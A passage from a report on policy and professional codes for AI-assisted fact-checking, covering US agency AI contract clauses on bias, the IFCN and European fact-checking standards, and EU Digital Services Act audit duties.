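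Agencies have been putting it into effect. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* as adaptable to the risk of each purchase.

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles much of the government's purchasing. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final version of its AI contract clause drops an earlier ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But the government may run its own automated tests for bias, and contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from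 the agency's normal regulations. A formal rulemaking still has to follow, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### Fact-checkers' codes and rules elsewhere

Professional codes come closer to the subject because they cover which claims a fact-checker chooses. They bind only organisations that want to belong.

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) has a code that forbids members from concentrating unduly on one side and requires them to publish how they select claims. Independent assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria. Applicants must be legally registered organisations, and no state, party or politician may control their editorial work. The IFCN planned a full review of the code for 2025 and 2026 that would consider generative AI, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*.

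European fact-checkers approved their own code in 2022, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Code of Standards*. It requires members to apply the same standard of evidence whoever made a claim and bars them from focusing unduly on one party. Two outside assessors, who don't know each other's identity, review each application. Someone other than the author must edit every fact-check before publication. A pipeline that publishes without human involvement would have difficulty meeting that rule unless the network accepted a second model as an editor.

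Neither code sets a threshold for "undue" imbalance or requires error rates by party or a swap test. An assessor could reasonably request both from an applicant that uses a language model. Enforcement may be uneven. Stremlau and colleagues report a study of European members that found their correction practices depended more on each organisation's culture than on shared rules, and that standards bodies did not systematically supervise them.

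The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess risks to elections and public debate and to pay for yearly independent audits. These duties could cover a bot like Grok when it answers on X, but the law does not prescribe a test of whether such a bot treats political parties alike. The duties do not apply to a small independent site like truth-bot.
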